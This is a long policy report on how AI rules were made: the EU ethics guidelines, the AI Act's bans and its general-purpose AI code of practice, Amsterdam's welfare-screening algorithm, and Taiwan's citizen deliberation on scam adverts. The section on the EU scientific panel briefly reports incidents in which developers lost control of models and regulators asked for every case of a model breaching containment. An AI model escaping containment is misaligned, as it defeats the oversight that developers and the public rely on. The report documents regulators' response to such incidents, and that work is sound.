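The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. Its 52 members came from companies, universities and civil society groups, and Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired it. In April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, criticized the guidelines that same day in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. He wrote that only four of the 52 members were ethicists. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by governments. By Metzinger's account, Ala-Pietilä asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable".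 Many industry members, and others who wanted a positive vision, then insisted on deleting the phrase "red lines". The published text uses "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called this "ethics washing", though he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

The Commission answered that ethics and commercial success go together because people will use AI only if they trust it. The members who disagreed with Metzinger could also reasonably argue that voluntary guidelines cannot ban anything. The group's April guidelines had used softer wording, but less than three months later it published recommendations to lawmakers, who could enact a ban, and called for one on the mass scoring of individuals.

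Metzinger was an unhappy participant describing private meetings, but he named the people involved, and the published text is consistent with his account. The guidelines recorded value conflicts poorly. They say that members do not necessarily agree with every sentence, but they do not say who wanted a ban or why. Warnock's committee had printed its dissents, whereas European lawmakers had to learn of this dispute from a newspaper.

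### What the Act bans

Eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025. They cover AI systems that:

- manipulate or deceive people in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploit people's age, disability or poverty with similar results
- score people on their behaviour or personality and treat them badly as a result
- predict that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
- build facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
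- infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- use biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- identify people in public places in real time for the police, with exceptions.

The ethics group asked for a ban on social scoring in 2019, and the Commission proposed one in April 2021, but only for public authorities. Two months later the EU's data protection authorities, who are standing expert regulators, jointly called for the ban to cover companies too. National governments accepted this in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, and the final Act covers both. The experts asked first each time, which is decent evidence of influence. But the Commission might have proposed a ban anyway, because China's plans for a "social credit" system had already made the practice notorious and a ban on scoring by European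 governments faced little opposition.

The ban on social scoring applies only when a score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to where the data came from, or to bad treatment out of proportion to what the person did. The Commission's February 2025 guidance gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud from information with no evident connection to fraud, such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse. An agency that used only relevant information would usually fall outside the ban and have to meet the conditions for high-risk systems instead.

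Facial recognition was much more contentious. In a draft leaked in January 2020, the Commission considered banning it in public places for three to five years, but it dropped the idea from the version published a month later. Civil society groups then started a campaign called Reclaim Your Face. Its official petition for a ban collected about 80,000 signatures, far short of the million that would have obliged the Commission to respond. The 2021 proposal banned police from using live identification except to look for victims, prevent attacks and find people suspected of serious crimes. The data protection authorities wanted a ban with no exceptions, and in June 2023 Parliament voted for one.

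Governments wanted to keep the exceptions for their police, and mostly succeeded. Under the final Act, a country must pass its own law before its police can use live identification, and the police need approval from a court or an independent authority. Parliament secured several other bans it had added in 2023, including the one on collecting images of faces from the internet. Governments narrowed some of these too, so the ban on reading emotions covers workplaces and schools but not police stations or borders.

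The expert regulators, the campaigners and a majority of Parliament all wanted the same limits on facial recognition but did not get them. They disagreed with the elected governments that ran the police about how much surveillance to accept in exchange for catching criminals, and those governments had the votes to decide.

### Drafting the code of practice

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply on 2 August 2025, are deliberately broad. A company whose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that could spread across the EU, must assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Europe's standards bodies would normally fill in the details, but this can take years, as *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) explains. The Act therefore called for a code of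 practice that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply. A company that does not sign must still comply and show this in some other way.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the Office selected them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. Among them were Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance.

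About 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part in developing the code. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions. The drafters published a first version in November 2024, which drew 354 responses, a second in December, which drew 336, and a third in March 2025. The final code was due on 2 May but appeared in July, about three weeks before the rules took effect.

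This large consultation involved organised groups and specialists but no lay panel, so it was not citizen deliberation. The 13 drafters decided which comments to accept.

### One clause in two drafts

The Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl allege in their investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, that the largest technology companies weakened the code. Their best evidence concerns discrimination.

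The second draft listed five dangers that every signatory had to treat as systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; loss of human oversight; and "large-scale, illegal discrimination". For discrimination, the drafters gave the example of models that many organisations use to make important decisions about people. If such a model were biased against one group, every hiring tool or benefits system built on it might be too.

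The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination from the compulsory risks to a list of risks "for potential consideration", leaving four compulsory. Companies had to define levels of unacceptable risk only for those four, a change that Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* singled out for criticism.

Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft had asked EU governments for exactly this change, in identical wording.

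The drafters gave a different reason for removing some risks. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can also be biased, so bias arguably does not fit that definition. The drafters added that some of the removed risks were serious, but that other laws and the Act's own rules on high-risk systems dealt with them better.

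Critics read the definition differently. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's preamble names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, argues that the Act's criteria for which models to cover already dealt with severity. It argues that developers of covered models should therefore have to address any systemic risk from them, including risks to fundamental rights. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen with their concerns.

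The drafters' legal argument is reasonable, but it does not explain the timing. The definition was the same in December as in March, and the second draft quoted it as one of the considerations behind the list that included discrimination, so something else changed the drafters' minds. They may simply have had more time, since they had written the second draft in about five weeks and warned readers that they had not yet reviewed all of it. They may also have been influenced by the responses, some of which sought a wider clause and others a narrower one. After the first draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) had asked them to widen the clause by deleting both "large-scale" and "illegal", because a small minority could suffer badly without the harm counting as large-scale. Or the reason may have been political. In February 2025, between the two drafts, Virkkunen promised that the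 code would not create "any extra burden" for companies.

The charge of capture only partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test. The Act's preamble gives an account of the public interest, and the drafts shifted away from it. The lobbying papers prove that two companies wanted the change and coordinated their request, but not that the request persuaded the drafters, who had a legal argument of their own. The companies probably contributed to the change, but it is impossible to tell how much.

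Other revisions were also mixed. The third draft no longer required companies to check the copyright status of data bought from others, only to make "reasonable efforts" to get information about it. It dropped all the performance indicators, although many had measured only paperwork, such as the percentage of commitments for which a company had a written procedure. But it defined harmful manipulation more fully and covered large-scale fraud. Industry was also divided. In its response, *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and was reportedly on the list for the developers' workshops, objected to the choice of compulsory risks.

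The final code restored some of the lost protection. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, signatories must list the possible risks from their model and, in doing so, consider risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination did not return to the four compulsory risks, but companies must now consider it before ruling it out. If the industry captured the code, it was weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

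### Who was in the room

Only model developers attended separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission justified this by calling them the "main addressees" of the code. That is a fair reason to consult them closely, because only they know whether a particular test is feasible, but it does not justify keeping the discussions from everyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that the organisers had promised to share the minutes with other participants but did not.

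Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the firms on the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations took part only in the working groups and plenary sessions, where they had to submit questions in advance through an app and could react to speakers only with emojis. Others could vote for the questions in the app. These organisations got their own workshop after the third draft, when, according to the free-expression group Article 19, the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Google had complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. They did, but the developers' few meetings with the chairs were far more useful than a place in the large online sessions.

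The investigation also found that the consultants helping the AI Office had links to the companies. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had won a partner award from Microsoft, and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, had Google and Meta as paying corporate members. The consultants reportedly organised meetings and summarised written comments, which gave them some influence over what the chairs read. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman, who handles complaints about EU institutions.

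Much of the report relies on anonymous sources, and its publishers campaign against corporate lobbying. But the Commission confirms that the separate workshops took place, and a named participant described the restrictions on everyone else.

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that in the final weeks of drafting, leading American companies held one-to-one meetings with the Commission and saw the latest text when others could not. Paul Nemitz had just retired as a senior Commission official and Amin Oueslati works on the Act at a non-profit organisation, so both know the process well, though neither is neutral. They argue that the Commission came to measure success by whether the companies signed, which let a company demand concessions by threatening not to. They also say the threat was weaker than it seemed, because the Commission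 could give the code general effect without any signatures. According to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, more than 40 academics and civil society organisations, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, warned against giving in that June.

Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) is more favorable. The London think tank called the process transparent and inclusive, and thought it gave other governments a "playbook" for making democratic decisions about AI. Soder and Prović make a similar case by comparing the code with ordinary technical standards, which industry experts often write in bodies that charge for membership. The code was open by that comparison. Its independent drafters published successive versions and explained many of the changes, which is why outsiders can trace the discrimination clause.

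Calling the process "transparent" still goes too far, because its most important meetings were closed. Chatham House seems to have recognized this, since it also asked the AI Office to publish a review of the drafting that would consider which meetings should be open and how to deal with lobbying by powerful companies. The Commission could have avoided much of the dispute with little effort by publishing the minutes of the developers' workshops with trade secrets removed and giving every participant the same text on the same day.

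### Who signed

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral, Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August, a day before the rules began to apply. Anthropic also signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the Act. It had announced its refusal in February, months before the text was final, so its decision is weak evidence about the final wording. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, none of them a Chinese developer.

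The signatures do not show whether the code is sensible or too weak, because companies sign rules they find acceptable in either case. These companies would also have had to obey the Act anyway. Soder and Prović note that the safety chapter builds on policies that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already had. The chapter mainly added fixed procedures, deadlines and a regulator entitled to see the results, backed by fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

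### Delay, and a critique of the whole approach

The drafters had defended the change on discrimination partly by pointing to the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these rules and linking their start to the availability of technical standards, which were late, with December 2027 as the final deadline for most uses. In May 2026 the member states' ambassadors confirmed that they agreed to a compromise text, according to the Council of the European Union's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026). The delay affects software that public authorities use to decide on benefits, and it weakens the argument that other rules would soon deal with biased AI.

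Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called the wider package of changes largely the result of lobbying by big technology firms, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. The pressure did not come only from American companies, as the heads of leading European companies had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. It is also unfair to penalise a company for breaking a rule before it can find out how to follow it. A government that wanted to avoid both problems could have kept the deadline for the simplest duties, such as keeping records and telling people that an AI system had helped to judge them.

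Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, see this loosening as a continuation of the EU's existing approach. They coded and compared the ethics guidelines, the Act and the code on matters such as the future each describes, the risks it names and the people it makes responsible. In their view, the EU consistently treats AI as inevitable and its dangers as technical problems that companies can manage. The guidelines at least presented ethics as a matter for continuing debate, whereas the code turns it into reports and audits and makes developers partners in their own regulation.

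The code's treatment of acceptable risk is the best support for this. Each signatory writes its own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable, then measures its model against them. The AI Office can challenge the result, but the company makes the first judgment on a question that concerns everyone who might be harmed. That question involves a conflict of values, which a public body is better placed to settle than a company.

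Other parts of the argument are weaker. Reading three documents can show how their writers framed AI but not whether companies caused that framing, so the article relies on other research to support its references to "regulatory capture". Its claim that the Act ignores the environmental costs of AI is too strong, because the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy use. The article's account fits the code far better than the bans, which prohibit some uses no matter how thoroughly a company documents them.

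The two scholars also write that the EU has used citizen deliberation to make its technology policies look legitimate, which they call "citizenwashing", citing an earlier study that Oleart co-wrote. The accusation is plausible because citizens' views had no clear route into the text. But Sclove and others make the same complaint about badly designed exercises elsewhere, and it is a reason to give panels a real question early enough for their answers to affect the decision.

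### The scientific panel

The European Commission announced the AI Act's scientific panel on 1 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). This was ten months after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply and two months before the AI Office could fine developers. The panel has 60 members, who serve in a personal capacity for two years and can be reappointed. No country can have more than three. Most members work at universities and the rest in public bodies, independent research or civil society, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. A separate advisory forum represents industry and other interested groups. This arrangement is a clear improvement on the 2018 ethics group, where specialists and companies with interests at stake negotiated a single text.

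The panel's role is advisory. It can formally alert the AI Office to a model it suspects of posing a systemic risk, and can ask the office to demand information from a developer. It also advises on how to test models and which ones to classify as risky. Only the Commission can fine a company or restrict its model.

Within months the panel had an urgent case, and on 9 October it held a special meeting with Virkkunen about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked for every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. The office would very probably have written to the companies without the panel,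 so the panel's influence was on the quality of the questions. On 23 November the members met in person for the first time, heard about the office's first enforcement actions, and began to plan work on subjects including cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

Four of the panel's members, including Bengio, also helped to write the code. They know well what each clause was meant to achieve, but they may be slow to conclude that a company can follow the code faithfully and still be dangerous. This risk is small because the panel has 56 other members. A more serious gap is that none of the 60 serves as a lay member. The panel is well qualified to estimate how likely a model is to escape its developer's control, but it has no special authority on how much of that risk Europeans should accept in return for better AI.

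## Amsterdam's welfare-screening algorithm

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing software, called Slimme Check (Smart Check), to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The EU's later AI Act would treat such a system as high-risk and allow it under certain conditions. Privacy officials and a consulting firm approved the software, but a council of benefit recipients and their advocates told the city to stop.

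Amsterdam had reason to be careful. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 because officials, using an algorithm to build risk profiles, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The city itself had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that rated applicants partly by neighbourhood, gender and whether they had children.

Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later obtained the city's code and documents. Their account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

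### What the software did

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records, call the applicant to city hall or sometimes visit the home unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator.

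Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first judgment. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Recipients must repay benefits they were not entitled to, and the city thought the software could spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that preventing such debts mattered more to the city than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

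The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates its score mainly by adding up a separate contribution from each input, so an official can see how much an applicant's savings, for example, raised the score. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and its designers tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

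Applicants who scored above 0.56 on Smart Check went to the investigators. According to *Researchworthiness*, the software's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the case deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third, in another department, decided on the benefit. The software could not refuse anyone a benefit, but a high score could lead to an investigation.

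The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab pointed out that if caseworkers had treated one ethnic group unfairly, the model could learn to do the same. The sample was also unrepresentative. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people.

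### Who approved it and who objected

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The officer worked for the city, and Deloitte had a €35,000 contract with the city. All three were well qualified to check the project against privacy law and good practice, and the city had done unusually well on both counts.

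The Participation Council advised the city on welfare. Its founding rules, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), allowed it 15 members and reserved at least a third of the seats for welfare recipients. The rest were for organisations that represented recipients, including trade unions, with at most one seat each. The mayor and aldermen, who form the city's executive, appointed the council's nominees. They had to consider its advice but did not have to follow it. The council was permanent, like an expert committee, but its members were there because they lived on benefits or represented people who did, so it could speak for organised recipients but not for the city's whole population.

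City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". According to the summary on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, the council's main objections were that inputs such as year of birth were discriminatory, that processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate, and that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

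The city accepted the first objection, dropping age and reducing the number of inputs. It responded to the second by taking more care to show that it used personal data responsibly, but this did not change how much data it used for each suspicious application. In response to the third, it listed Smart Check in the public register and later gave the reporters several versions of the model. But it told the elected city council about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start and a year after the Participation Council's letter. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green city councillor, thought it was clear that the elected members were "being informed" and not asked to vote.

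The Participation Council wanted the city to stop work on Smart Check, but the city continued without the council's involvement. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported it because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may have been right that it would never have agreed. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, said that everyone on the council had distrusted the project from the start. Their opposition is therefore weak evidence that this model was worse than others. But whether to score benefit applicants at all is a value judgment, and the council's members were entitled to make it before they saw any test results.

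At least one expert agreed with them. Hans de Zwart, a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences and a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, advised the city on its AI systems. When he saw the plan in February 2023, he concluded that it had "unfixable problems". Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews algorithms for government ministries, would allow software to profile welfare recipients, but only under strictly defined conditions.

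### Three applications in a hundred

The Participation Council wrote that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The argument depends on how many honest applicants the city would investigate for each fraudulent application it found.

If 30 of 1,000 applications were fraudulent, and the software caught 80 percent of those and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the rest, investigators would examine 24 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones, or about four honest applicants for each fraudulent one. The 80 and 10 percent rates are invented for illustration. To flag equal numbers of honest and fraudulent applicants, the software would have to flag only one honest applicant in 40. The Office of Technology Assessment had described the same problem with screening employees by polygraph. The city would also have scored the personal data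 of all 1,000 people to find the 24 fraudulent applications.

The city could reply that caseworkers face the same 3 percent fraud rate. If they flag 70 applicants in 1,000 and a little over half have done nothing wrong, they investigate about 40 honest people to find about 30 problems. The software had to do better than that, and with the invented rates it would do much worse. The council's figure may also be too low, since nobody knows how many bad applications caseworkers miss. It also covers only fraud, while the city wanted to catch honest mistakes too, before they turned into debts.

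Better data could settle these points, but not how many honest people the city may investigate to spare one person a debt. The council and the city's executive disagreed about that. The elected city council was the right body to decide, but it had no chance to do so before the pilot.

### Which kind of fairness

The city also had to decide what to count as bias. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures of bias for the first version of the model, comparing applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

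| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harsher on Dutch applicants by the last. These figures imply that about 60 percent of non-Dutch cases were labelled as worth investigating, compared with 47 percent of Dutch cases. When the groups differ like this, a model that makes mistakes cannot score equally for both on every measure. The labels came from investigators' judgments, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

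The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The choice was reasonable and the city explained it, but it was as much a value judgment as anything in the Participation Council's letter.

In May 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications. Investigators rechecked the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

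The developers then reweighted the training data. They gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more among cases labelled as worth investigating, and did the reverse among the other cases. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In the city's internal tests, the model was now 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

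De Zwart wrote to the city that correcting bias in this way has no natural end. A model can treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women. If the developers correct that, the model may still be unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes. The groups also get smaller with each step, which makes the bias harder to detect.

### The 2023 pilot

The city ran the pilot in the spring and summer of 2023, though sources disagree on the exact months. The software scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

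According to the city's summary, Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, but the bias test was inconclusive. The journalists found that the software mostly increased the number of investigations and was about as likely as caseworkers to find a real problem. They also found that the bias had reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters sent the city their tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned the totals.

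The disagreement about false positives may partly be over whether to measure their number or their proportion. The city's stated goal was to reduce the proportion. In an invented example, caseworkers flag 100 people and are wrong about 55, while the software flags 140 and is wrong about 75. The proportion of mistakes falls from 55 to 54 percent, but 20 more people are investigated needlessly. This cannot fully reconcile the accounts, because the city reported in its summary that the number fell. The journalists' version deserves more weight because they published their data and code, but it still depends on totals from the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

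Neither side had a good comparison between Smart Check and caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center account describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the software, but Lighthouse Reports' methodology says the software fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, the city could compare Smart Check only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period. The city could have avoided this problem by sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers.

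The pilot was also small for a test of bias. If it had wrongly flagged 80 people (again an invented figure) from equal numbers of men and women, a 22 percent gap would mean about 44 women and 36 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. The city could therefore call its test inconclusive even though the journalists measured a clear difference. The reversal by nationality was large and is harder to dismiss.

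Lighthouse Reports thinks the score needed to trigger an investigation was probably too low, because the software had learned from a sample in which more than half the cases were suspicious. Raising the required score would have been easy, but would not necessarily have removed the bias.

### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown that it needed the project enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the elected city council that he had decided to stop the pilot because he could not be certain that the software would not discriminate. De Koning and others had wanted about another year to improve it. In April 2024 the elected council agreed with the alderman.

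Abandoning Smart Check was a change of plan for Amsterdam. The city had spent an estimated €500,000 on the project, besides the Deloitte contract. In a letter responding to the city's audit office on 10 October 2023, Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) acknowledged that algorithms can be biased but did not favour a ban. The alderman gave up the project six weeks later.

It is hard to measure how much the Participation Council influenced that decision. It had given the same warning 20 months earlier, and the city had carried on. The pilot's results were the most direct cause, and de Zwart's advice arrived just as the alderman had to respond to them. Groot Wassink later said that other parties would "have rightly criticized" him if he had continued with a biased algorithm. The council had probably made that criticism more likely, but he would have had strong reasons to stop even without its letter. The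 council had a much clearer influence on the algorithm's inputs, because the city had planned to use age and dropped it after the council objected. The official approvals had little lasting effect on either the inputs or the decision to stop.

The city ended one project but adopted no rule on profiling. Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, but a later alderman could decide otherwise. In June 2026 Amnesty International called on governments to stop using risk-profiling algorithms immediately and to ban them (van Trigt 2026, *Amnesty International*).

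### The bias that was already there

When the city stopped the pilot, it went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this hard to accept and said the city had in effect decided to keep one set of biases to avoid another. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than human officials. The caseworkers could not have met Groot Wassink's demand for certainty either.

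This is the best argument against the decision. Bias among officials also exists outside Amsterdam. In October, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported on an internal analysis at the UWV, the national benefits agency, which found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly.

Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always said so, but she argued that the city had been working on the wrong problem. She and other advocates wanted it to deal with rising living costs, the burden of paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. The city had chosen to focus on whom to investigate, and neither the approvals nor the bias tests could change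 that choice.

Still, the city should have addressed the caseworkers' bias. Through Smart Check, it had measured that bias, which few governments do, and it could have used the results to retrain caseworkers or check a random sample of their decisions. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

### The end of the Participation Council

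On 12 December 2023, about two weeks after the alderman's announcement, the city's executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council. The elected council agreed on 24 January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) cites an evaluation that found the system was not working properly. In the meantime the city would consult organisations that represented recipients.

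Nothing in the record links the abolition of the Participation Council to Smart Check, though the timing looks bad. The rules had always required an evaluation every three years, and by then the alderman had done what the council wanted. A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a new advisory council of six to twelve members, over which the executive has more control. The executive chose the first members, and a committee half appointed by the executive nominates new ones. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join. The city says this gives other people a turn, but it also kept out the members who had argued against Smart Check.

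In October 2025 the city also opened seats to people whom the executive judges to have relevant expertise or ties to recipients. It aims to keep at least six seats for recipients and their organisations (Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025)). The new council gets more help than the old one, including staff who explain policy and draft its advice according to its wishes. This may well make the council more competent, but the city will have had a larger part in choosing the people it consults the next time it proposes software like Smart Check.

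## Taiwan's 2024 citizen deliberation on AI-generated scam advertising

On 23 March 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held an afternoon online discussion with 447 people about AI and false information. Four months later, the legislature passed a law on scam advertising. It requires large platforms to check who their advertisers are, make sure advertisements disclose AI-generated faces, and share liability for victims' losses if they leave up a scam they know about. Audrey Tang, the minister at the time, says the participants' ideas became the law. Of the cases in this report, Taiwan's best supports the idea that ordinary people can quickly shape a limit on AI. Amsterdam, by comparison, took 20 months to stop its welfare software after the Participation Council objected.

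### Scams with famous faces

The advertisements used the names and faces of well-known people to sell fake investments. Taipei Times (2023) gave the examples of Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Sophie Chang, whose husband founded the chipmaker TSMC. Tang recalls that an AI-generated deepfake of Huang sometimes talked to people who clicked on it.

Police ordered platforms to remove 140,000 fake advertisements from January 2023 to July 2024, more than 90 percent of them videos on Facebook and YouTube, according to Taipei Times (2024). One gang spent NT$250 million (about $8 million) on fraudulent advertising in a year and a half, nearly six times what the government spent on warning people about fraud in 2023.

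The platforms earned money from scam advertising. *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, a Reuters investigation that Interaksyon (2026) republished, drew on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook. Meta's staff had calculated that about 18 percent of its advertising in Taiwan, worth some $342 million a year, broke its rules against false advertising or banned products.

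### One afternoon online

The ministry commissioned the exercise from National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, which worked with Stanford University. The universities used deliberative polling, in which a sample of people answers the same questionnaire before and after discussing the subject. The exercise produced survey figures rather than the joint report a Danish panel would have written.

The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random mobile numbers from 111, the government's official number. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* reports that 1,760 people, less than 1%, sent valid replies. The organisers chose among them to match the population by gender, age and region, and also recruited some digital workers directly. The 447 participants met in 44 online groups, 12 of them for digital workers.

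Seven scholars advised on the briefing material. Participants watched two short videos, discussed the options in groups of about ten, and chose questions for a panel of eight experts. Stanford's software managed the speaking order, timed each speaker, prompted quiet members to talk, and transcribed the discussion.

According to a transcript on archive.tw (2024), a ministry official told British civil servants in May 2024 that the event was "statistically representative of the entire Taiwan". Tang has said that the sample also matched the population by education and occupation. The ministry's own figures contradict this. About 88 percent of those surveyed had a college or graduate degree, far above the national share. The organisers wanted about 54 percent to be people who need a computer or the internet for work, but 93 percent were. A lottery can't correct for people who ignore the invitation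 unless the organisers also balance the sample by education.

### What the participants supported

The ministry asked about "information integrity", which covers false news and forged documents as well as fraud, rather than about scam advertising specifically. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists the four topics: whether to strengthen platforms' self-regulation or government supervision, and how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to information integrity, help users maintain it and raise standards for it.

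The survey covered 436 of the participants, who rated each proposal from 0 to 10. The ministry counted a rating of 6 or more as agreement. It published the percentage who agreed with each proposal after the discussion and how much that percentage had changed, so the earlier percentage can be calculated.

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
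| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should impose substantial fines on platforms that harm it by misusing AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until their operators correct them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

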